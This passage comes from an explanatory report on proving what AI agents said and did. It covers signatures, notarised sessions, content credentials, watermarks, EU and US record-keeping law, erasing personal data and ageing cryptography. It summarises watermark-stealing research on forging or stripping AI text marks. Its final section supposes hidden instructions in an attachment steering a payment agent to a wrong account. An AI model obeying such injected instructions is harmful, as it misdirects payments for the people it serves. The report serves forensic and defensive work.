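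A model's token probabilities also contain a kind of signature. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) shows that their logarithms lie on a high-dimensional ellipse that is specific to the model and hard to reproduce without its secret parameters. Checking whether probabilities fit the ellipse requires those parameters, so the method works like a message authentication code. The paper describes a hypothetical law requiring providers to give their ellipses to a trusted third party, which could then settle whether a provider had generated a harmful output. The parties would need to have saved the probabilities as well as the text.

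### Notarised web sessions

The vendor can obtain evidence of a response even if the provider won't sign it. The harness and the provider communicate over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. The provider's server proves its identity with a certificate, but both sides then protect the data with the same secret keys. The vendor could therefore forge a record of the session, just as the bank in the earlier example could compute a false tag with the shared numbers 5 and 7.

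A notarised session prevents this by never giving the vendor the complete keys while the session is open. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025), in *VET Your Agent*, use the method to authenticate an agent's outputs when its operator may be dishonest. With TLSNotary, the software they chose, it works as follows:

1. The harness and an outside notary jointly open a connection to the provider's server. Neither can complete the session alone, but the server handles it like any other connection.
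2. Together they encrypt the request and process the reply. Only the harness can read the text.
3. At the end, the notary signs a short commitment to the whole exchange.
4. The vendor shows the company the relevant parts, such as the invoice and the payment request, and hides others, such as its access key.
5. The company checks these parts against the notary's signature and confirms the server's identity.

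The time notarisation adds depends on the length of the text, not the size of the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5, a direct call took 1.8 seconds and a notarised one about 2.5. The harness resends the conversation with every request, so by the 32nd message a notarised call took 6.6 seconds. Across the five models tested, notarisation made the first call 16% to 77% slower, and the 32nd took 1.9 to 7.9 times as long as a direct call.

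The notary's data limit may be a bigger obstacle. The public notary in the tests accepted only 4 kilobytes of outgoing data per session, and a 3,500-token request from the purchasing agent is roughly 14 kilobytes. The company would need a notary with a higher limit, such as the 64-kilobyte ones that Grigor and colleagues ran themselves.

A notary that colludes with the vendor can sign an invented conversation, so the company should choose the notary. Several organisations could share the role, or the notary could run on attested hardware. The attested hardware made sessions about 12% slower. The company still has to trust the provider's server, because the record shows what the server sent but not which model ran. If the harness used a reseller, the record would prove only what the reseller sent.

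Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't show when a session took place. A vendor could present an old session as new, or ask the same question several times and show only the answer it preferred. The company could detect old sessions by supplying a new random number for each invoice and requiring the harness to include it in the request, but this would not reveal repeated attempts.

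A faster alternative is to send the traffic through an attested server that records it, which added at most about 20% to the time of a call. But the server handles the text unencrypted, so a flaw in its hardware protection could expose confidential invoices. Grigor and colleagues built a trading agent that uses such a server for public market prices and notarised sessions for its calls to Claude. A trading decision took 5.8 seconds with this setup, and 4.2 seconds when the attested server also handled the calls to Claude.

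Notarised sessions also work for tool results. The vendor could use one to prove that a payment confirmation came from the bank, without asking the bank to sign it.

### Content credentials

When a picture or report circulates among strangers, evidence of its origin has to travel with it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, maintains a standard for attaching that evidence. The program that creates a file adds a manifest, which can state that AI generated the content and which software was involved. The manifest also contains a hash of the content, and the software's maker or user signs the manifest with a certified key. If even one pixel changes, the content no longer matches the hash and the check fails. An editing program that supports the standard can add a second manifest that refers to the first, so readers can trace the file's history. Guan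 points out that C2PA was built to record the history of media files, not exchanges between a customer and a model.

Anyone can remove a manifest by taking a screenshot, and many websites delete it when they compress an uploaded picture. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with content credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told users that it wasn't real. A missing manifest is therefore no evidence that a person made the content. The standard partly addresses this with an invisible watermark in the picture that leads to a copy of the manifest in an online database. This works only if the watermark survives and the reader's software looks for it.

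A valid manifest can also be misleading. In 2025, a user found that Nikon's Z6III camera would sign a picture from another camera if the photographer combined it with a new exposure. Nikon withdrew the certificates.

Text loses its credentials even more easily. A PDF file can contain a manifest, but copying a sentence from the PDF into an email copies only the characters.

### Statistical watermarks

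A statistical watermark puts the evidence into the choice of words. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) described a simple scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A version with a secret key works as follows:

1. Before drawing a token, the software hashes the previous token together with the key, and uses the result to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens.
2. It adds a small bonus to the score of every green token.
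3. It draws a token as usual.

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a bonus of 1 for the second token would raise its probability from 0.24 to 0.47. Someone with the key can later repeat the division for each token and count the green ones. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, and *g* of the text's *n* tokens are green, the test statistic is:

z = (g − γn) / √(γ(1 − γ)n)

Kirchenbauer and colleagues report a watermark if *z* exceeds 4, which should happen for about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. Suppose half the vocabulary is green. A text with 140 green tokens out of 200 has a *z* of 5.7, which is strong evidence of a watermark. A text with 14 out of 20 has the same proportion, but its *z* is only 1.8, and about 6% of unmarked texts of that length would have at least as many green tokens.

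The payment request is a poor candidate for watermarking because it is short and its wording is nearly fixed. A small bonus would rarely affect a copied account number, and a large one might change the digits.

Watermarks work better on longer prose. Google has used one in Gemini. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) analysed user feedback on nearly 20 million Gemini responses and found that the watermark did not reduce their quality.

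Paraphrasing weakens a watermark but may not remove it. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people thoroughly rewrite watermarked texts. The detector then needed 800 tokens on average, more than most emails contain, to recognise the watermark at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000.

Forgery is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to use a watermark as evidence. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, queried marked models and learned enough about the hidden rules to imitate or remove the marks. They succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, for less than $50. With the simple scheme, a provider also can't publish the key to let everyone check for the mark, because anyone with the key could forge it. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can usually leave the watermark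 out, because the software that draws the tokens adds it.

### Surviving a copy or detecting an edit

Suppose the purchasing agent writes a 200-token report recommending payment to the account ending in 4471, and 140 of the tokens are green. An employee changes the number to 9026, which turns two green tokens red. The provider's signature on the report is no longer valid, but *z* falls only from 5.7 to 5.4. The detector would still attribute the whole report, including the inserted account number, to the provider's model.

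Suppose a manager copies 120 tokens of the original report into an email. The signature can't verify the excerpt on its own, but if 70% of its tokens are green, *z* is 4.4 and the watermark is still detectable.

| Method | Who can check it | Copying a passage | Changing one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's signature | Anyone with the public key | Check fails without the full response | Check fails |
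| Notarised session | Anyone who trusts the notary and the server | Check fails without the session record | Check fails |
| C2PA manifest | Anyone with suitable software | Manifest is lost | Check fails |
| Watermark | Usually only the holder of the key | Mark survives in a long enough passage | Mark survives |

The company needs a signature or a notarised session to prove the exact text of the payment request, because the dispute is about four digits. A watermark is more useful to a website that wants to label AI-generated articles and doesn't need to prove their exact wording.

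### The EU marking duty

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output, in machine-readable form, as artificially generated or manipulated. Systems that came on the market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from that day, and older systems had until 2 December 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The later deadline comes from an amendment to the Act that has been in force since 27 July (Cobalt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

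The Act defines a "provider" as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The purchasing agent's vendor, as well as the company that runs the model, may therefore have to mark the agent's outputs. The Act exempts systems that only assist with standard editing. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and providers don't have to mark content published before the rules applied.

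The Act doesn't prescribe one technique. The European Commission has published a voluntary code of practice with steps for compliance (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026). The code's first draft, from December 2025, called for combining signed metadata with invisible watermarks because no single technique was sufficient.

The mark only has to show that AI generated or altered the content. It doesn't have to identify the model, agent or principal, so even a correctly marked payment request would not show which of the four companies was responsible for the wrong account number.

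## Keeping the evidence for years and meeting legal duties

The AI Act's logging rules cover far fewer systems than its marking duty does, because they apply only to high-risk systems. An agent that pays suppliers' invoices is probably not high-risk. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists the areas in which a stand-alone system can be high-risk: biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice. If the vendor also sold an agent that screens job applicants, the logging rules would probably apply to it.

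### What the AI Act requires

Three articles contain the main duties.

| Article | Who must comply | Duty | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Whoever develops and sells the system | Build it so that it can record events automatically | The system's lifetime |
| 19 | The same party | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |
| 26 | Whoever uses the system | Keep the logs under its control | At least six months |

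In Article 12, "lifetime" describes how long the system must be able to record events, not how long anyone must keep the records. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, requires logs that help identify risks and substantial modifications, support monitoring after the system's sale, and let users monitor its operation. It specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

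Under the Act, the hiring agent's vendor is the "provider" and the company using the agent is the "deployer". The firm that runs the underlying model is neither. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* explains that a general-purpose model doesn't become high-risk when someone builds a high-risk system on it. The firm running the model therefore has no duty under these articles to keep its copy of the output, even though that is the best independent copy.

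Both retention duties cover only the logs a party controls, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* and the European Commission's *Article 26*. If the vendor hosts the harness, the company may control almost no logs, and the retention duty doesn't entitle it to the vendor's. A system also often outlasts the contract with the vendor that keeps its logs, according to a guide by the software firm Flux Point Studios. The contract should therefore require the vendor to give the company regular copies of the logs. Under a different rule, banks and other regulated financial institutions keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires.

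The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for a legal dispute. In Germany, the usual limitation period for a contract claim is three years, counted from the end of the year in which the claim arose and the claimant learned of it. A customer could therefore bring a claim over a January 2027 payment as late as December 2030, more than three years after the minimum period for that month's logs ended. In a hospital scenario from Ojewale and colleagues, a patient safety office notices delayed follow-ups only several months after doctors began using an AI system to draft their notes. Investigators need to know how often doctors accepted its drafts with few changes. A hospital that deleted its logs after six months might have lost the records from the first weeks.

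Other laws often require longer retention. German companies must keep accounting vouchers, including invoices, for eight years, whether a person or an agent paid them.

### Whether the Act requires cryptographic logs

Some vendors claim that it does. EmpowerID's *Your AI Agent Audit Trail Is Probably Just a Log File* (2026) states that structured logs do not satisfy the Act and that cryptographic receipts do. In support, it cites Article 53, which covers documentation for general-purpose models, Article 14, which covers designing systems for human oversight, and Annex IV, which lists the contents of technical documentation. It does not cite any of the three logging articles.

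The claim is a misreading of those articles, which do not mention hashes, signatures or tamper evidence. An ordinary log file could comply if the system writes it automatically and it covers the relevant events. Signing and hash-chaining a log would not make it comply if those events were missing.

The article in Help Net Security, by the developer of a tool that signs agents' logs, makes a more careful argument. It concedes that Article 12 does not say "tamper-proof", but argues that a log has no value as evidence if its owner could have secretly altered it and cannot show that they didn't. "No value" is too strong, because METR's investigators established most of what happened in the attack on Hugging Face from ordinary transcripts. An alterable log is also more convincing when it damages the party that kept it, so the company would hardly need a hash chain to believe the vendor's own log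 if it showed the harness replacing the account number.

The argument is much stronger when a party relies on its own log to clear itself. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a post on the Commission's discussion platform Futurium, describes the problem as whether an outsider can believe the log without believing the operator. A regulator could also conclude that an easily altered log does not provide the "level of traceability" that Article 12 requires for a system's purpose. Cryptographic logging is therefore a sensible precaution against such a challenge, but the articles do not require it.

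What the records leave out may be a bigger problem than a lack of tamper evidence. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that records of inputs, outputs and tool calls are insufficient for high-risk work that people and AI systems do together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or ineffective oversight. In the hiring example, a perfect record of the agent's scores wouldn't show whether the recruiter had read any applications before accepting the scores.

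### Postponed dates and unfinished standards

The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. The amendment that extended the marking deadline also postponed these duties, so the many guides that give 2 August 2026 are out of date. On artificialintelligenceact.eu, an unofficial copy of the Act, *Article 12* gives the new dates but *Article 19* gives the old one. White & Case report that the postponement covers most of the duties in Chapter III, which contains both articles.

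The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal) is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published only a standard on quality management, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated that month.

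Two logging standards are in preparation, the international ISO/IEC 24970 and the European prEN 18229-1. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international standard supplies the technical basis and the European one connects it to the Act. In June, ISO/IEC 24970 was a final draft and prEN 18229-1 was open for comment. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), gives 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition of the international standard. That would leave companies less than six months before the first duties apply.

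The drafts do not appear to require hash chains. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, describes requirements for secure storage, backups, and rules on who may read, write or delete logs. It does not mention hash chains or signatures, and it notes that the international draft does not prescribe a fixed format. The European draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has a clause on protecting logs. Its requirements are probably brief, because the table of contents lists the clause on the same page as the clauses on storage and retention.

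The Commission has not filled the gap either. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and that guidance on compliance is to follow.

### US record-keeping and evidence rules

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 12, so whether an agent's records must be kept depends on the business that uses it. California's employment regulations, for example, require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years.

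The US rule closest to a tamper-evidence requirement is the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4, which requires securities brokers to keep many records for three or six years. Brokers once had to store electronic records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. Since a 2022 amendment, they may instead use a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, identifies the person responsible where applicable, and can recreate the original. The rule doesn't require hashes or an outside witness.

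If the payment dispute reached a US federal court, the vendor would first have to authenticate its transcript. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, it could present evidence that its recording system produces accurate results. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing, which can avoid the need to call a witness. Rule 902(14) allows the same kind of certification for copied data, usually by matching hash values, according to the drafters' note. A matching hash shows that the copy is identical to the file on the vendor's server, but it doesn't show that the file's contents are true. The vendor must notify the company that it plans to use either certification, and the company can still challenge the records.

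Hearsay rules exclude many out-of-court statements, but only statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map marker placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay. The harness's record of a tool call would probably not be hearsay either. The text of the supplier's invoice is a person's statement, so it might need the business records exception to be admitted.

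In August 2025, the federal judiciary published for comment a proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability test for expert testimony to some machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. The rule would matter more for a model's conclusions about a thousand transcripts than for a simple list of payments.

Some laws make tamper-evident records easier to use in court. Vermont law presumes that a properly certified blockchain record is authentic, but not that its contents are true. In the EU, courts presume that a time-stamp from an officially qualified service shows the correct time and that the data has not changed since. A company expecting a dispute in the EU should therefore prefer a qualified service.

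Routine deletion also has to stop once a party expects a lawsuit, so an operator must be able to suspend an automatic six-month deletion schedule. If a US party loses electronic records because it failed to take reasonable steps to preserve them, and nobody can replace them, the court can order measures to repair the harm. The court can tell the jury to presume the lost records were unfavourable, but only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them.

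### Outside auditors under the White House accord

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Both deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from 29 September.

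The dates do not determine whether auditors will be able to read agents' transcripts, copy them or search the systems that store them. This access matters because METR could only request data from OpenAI, and the first set it received was far from complete. An auditor would be in a stronger position if it had the right to choose samples and if the company had deposited fingerprints of its logs before any incident. Even then, an audit of a model provider would not cover the harness of a small software vendor that uses the provider's model.

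### Erasing personal data from an append-only log

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to delete personal data they no longer need and gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases. A payment log can contain personal data, for instance if the supplier is a self-employed electrician or an entry names the manager who approved the payment. But if the company deletes an entry from a hash chain, the next link no longer matches.

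Despite the right to erasure, a company may keep data that another law requires it to keep or that it needs for a legal claim. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act* describes the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. The company still needs a deletion date for each kind of record and a log that remains usable after it deletes those records.

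The usual solution is to keep personal data out of the chain:

1. The recorder encrypts each entry's content with its own randomly chosen key and stores the result outside the log.
2. It hashes the content together with a long random number, and puts only the hash in the log. It encrypts the random number along with the content.
3. It keeps the keys in a separate store, with a deletion date for each.
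4. On that date, or after a valid request for erasure, the company destroys the key and its backups, and deletes the encrypted content wherever it can.

The hash stays in place, so every later link and Merkle proof still works, but nobody, including the company, can read the erased entry.

The random number is necessary because outsiders can test guesses against a plain hash. If they knew everything in a payment record except the last four digits of the account number, they would have only 10,000 possibilities to try. If an unknown 128-bit random number is hashed with the record, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities for each account number.

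The way the recorder creates its keys also matters. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, a single master secret generates a key for each batch, which in turn generates the key for each event:

K_t = HKDF(master, batch number), k_{t,i} = HKDF(K_t, event ID)

HKDF, a standard key-derivation function, can produce a separate key for each event from one master secret. Separate keys make it easy to show an auditor only a few events, but destroying one event's key doesn't erase that event, because anyone with the master secret can derive the key again. Destroying the master secret would erase the whole log, so to erase one event, the operator would have to delete every copy of its encrypted content. Independent random keys avoid this problem, and 100,000 keys of 32 bytes take up only 3.2 MB.

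Regulators doubt that destroying a key always counts as erasure. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, France's data protection authority, the CNIL, wrote that making data practically inaccessible comes close to the effect of erasure, but that the data still exists and someone would have to assess whether the two are equivalent. In its draft blockchain guidelines of April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, treats encrypted and hashed personal data as still personal. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain where this conflicts with data protection principles.

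An encrypted record on a public network could become readable if a weakness is later found in the cipher, and nobody can recall the copies. It is therefore safer to publish only the root of each batch, as Bindschaedler and colleagues do, and to keep even encrypted content where the company can delete it. Their log also leaves the tool's name, the time and the recorder's identity unencrypted, so destroying the keys would not remove them. Together, these details may reveal when a particular employee was working.

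Whether a hash is personal data can depend on who holds it. In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data under a pseudonym is not necessarily personal for a recipient that cannot reasonably identify the person. A witness that stores only roots therefore has a good argument that the GDPR doesn't apply to those roots, but the company has no such argument while it still holds the content. The rules may change, because the EU institutions were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in August 2026.

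### Ageing cryptography

A log that must last eight years may outlive the algorithms that protect it. *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reports that each company, while testing unreleased models, separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They say that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards for algorithms designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

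The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed that the discovery is valid and concerns algorithms now in use. The company in the payment dispute can't tell from this whether its log uses an affected algorithm. It already had a reason to plan a change of algorithm, because a large enough quantum computer would break RSA and the elliptic-curve signatures that most systems use. In a 2024 draft plan, NIST proposed disallowing both after 2035.

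A log depends on several kinds of algorithm, and they fail in different ways.

| Algorithm that fails | What an attacker could do | What protects older records |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Sign a new record with an old date | A time-stamp made earlier with an algorithm that is still sound |
| Hash | Possibly substitute another text with the same fingerprint | A second fingerprint made earlier with a sound hash function |
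| Encryption | Read any copy of the content made earlier | Nothing, unless all copies are gone |

Fingerprints held by another party are more durable than signatures. If the bank stored the log's root hash in 2026 and can show that its own records are reliable, that hash can still be used to check the log after every signature algorithm of that year has been broken, as long as the hash function remains secure.

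### Renewing time-stamps in time

Archivists can preserve old signatures with Evidence Record Syntax, a 2007 IETF standard that describes one kind of renewal for ageing signatures and another for ageing hash functions.

Suppose the vendor signs a log root in 2026 and an outside authority time-stamps it with an RSA signature. In 2027 the vendor obtains a second time-stamp, signed with a post-quantum algorithm, that covers both the root and the first time-stamp. If someone learns to forge RSA signatures in 2031, a judge in 2034 can still establish that the root existed in 2026. The second time-stamp is still sound and shows that the first existed in 2027. Nobody could forge RSA signatures then, so the first time-stamp is genuine.

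If the vendor had waited until 2032, the second time-stamp would prove only that the first existed by 2032. By then, a forger could have made a time-stamp dated 2026, and no later renewal could rule that out.

This kind of renewal requires only the old time-stamps, so a company can renew a whole archive by time-stamping one root that covers them all. Replacing an ageing hash function takes more work, because the company has to hash the original records again with a new function, combine the results with the old time-stamps, and have an authority time-stamp the combination. To do this, it must still have the records' full contents. For erased entries, it can preserve only the hash and the metadata.

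The method assumes that people learn of a weakness before anyone exploits it. The joint statement shows that a laboratory can know about a weakness before the public does, and a less scrupulous discoverer might keep it secret. Companies should therefore renew years before an algorithm is expected to become unsafe. They can also sign each root with two unrelated algorithms, so a forger would have to break both.

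A future examiner also needs the means to check a signature. An agent's certificate issued in 2026 may have lasted only an hour, and its issuer may have closed since. The archive should contain the certificates, evidence that they had not been revoked, the attestation reports, the reference measurements and the verification software. A standard that ISO (2026) published in May covers systems for keeping stored electronic information trustworthy over time, but not whether the information was trustworthy before it was stored.

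### The size of post-quantum signatures

Post-quantum signatures are much larger than the ones they replace. Ed25519, a common elliptic-curve method, produces signatures of 64 bytes. ML-DSA-65, from one of NIST's post-quantum standards, produces signatures of 3,309 bytes. For a log of 100,000 events, the totals are:

| What the recorder signs | Ed25519 | ML-DSA-65 |
|---|---|---|
| Every event | 6.4 MB | About 331 MB |
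| One root per 100 events | 64 KB | About 3.3 MB |

Signing one root per batch therefore takes about half the space of signing every event with the older method. To prove a single event, the company presents the signed root and an inclusion proof of up to seven hashes, which adds at most 224 bytes.

Few companies would struggle to store 331 MB. Batching matters more when every message must carry a signature or when a slow security device produces the signatures. However, batching delays the signing of events. If each of the purchasing agent's 200 daily payments produced ten events, a batch of 100 would take about 24 minutes to fill in an eight-hour day. Signing a root every minute would shorten the delay and still need only 1.6 MB of storage a day.

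### After the model's retirement

Good cryptography can preserve the record of a payment for decades, but the model that requested it may be unavailable within a year or two. Signatures, time-stamps and any proofs made earlier remain valid. Without the model's weights, however, no one can replay the request or make a new mathematical proof of an old answer. Statistical tests also have nothing to compare against unless someone has saved enough samples of the model's output.

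When a model is no longer available, the most serious loss may be the ability to test causes. Suppose an investigator suspects that hidden instructions in an attachment led the model to choose the account ending in 9026. If the model were still available, the investigator could run the recorded input 100 times with the attachment and 100 times without it. If the model chose 9026 in 95 runs with the attachment and none without it, the attachment would be the likely cause. A log can show that the attachment was in the input, but not what the model would have done without it. Running the test on a successor model would show only how the successor behaves.

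Providers' policies give customers limited help. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, published in November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That keeps a later replay possible in principle, but it doesn't give a customer or a court access to the weights, and it would not bind whoever bought them after a bankruptcy. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates and recommended replacements, but not how long OpenAI will store a model.

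An exact replay would also require the provider to keep the serving software, settings and seeds. Storing a 140-gigabyte model costs a few dollars a month at ordinary cloud prices. Providers of closed models have more reason to worry about theft than about this cost, so a customer could ask them to leave a sealed copy with an independent custodian or promise to run tests on request during the limitation period.

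With an open-weight model, the company can store its own copy. With a closed model, it can still rerun requests during the notice period before the shutdown, which is at least 60 days for Anthropic's models. The purchasing agent makes about 1,000 payments a year above 40,000 euros. Rerunning each of those requests ten times would take around 35 million input tokens and cost from tens to a few hundred dollars on most models. The company could time-stamp the answers and store them with the log. It should run tests of suspected causes first, because it can't repeat those after the shutdown.
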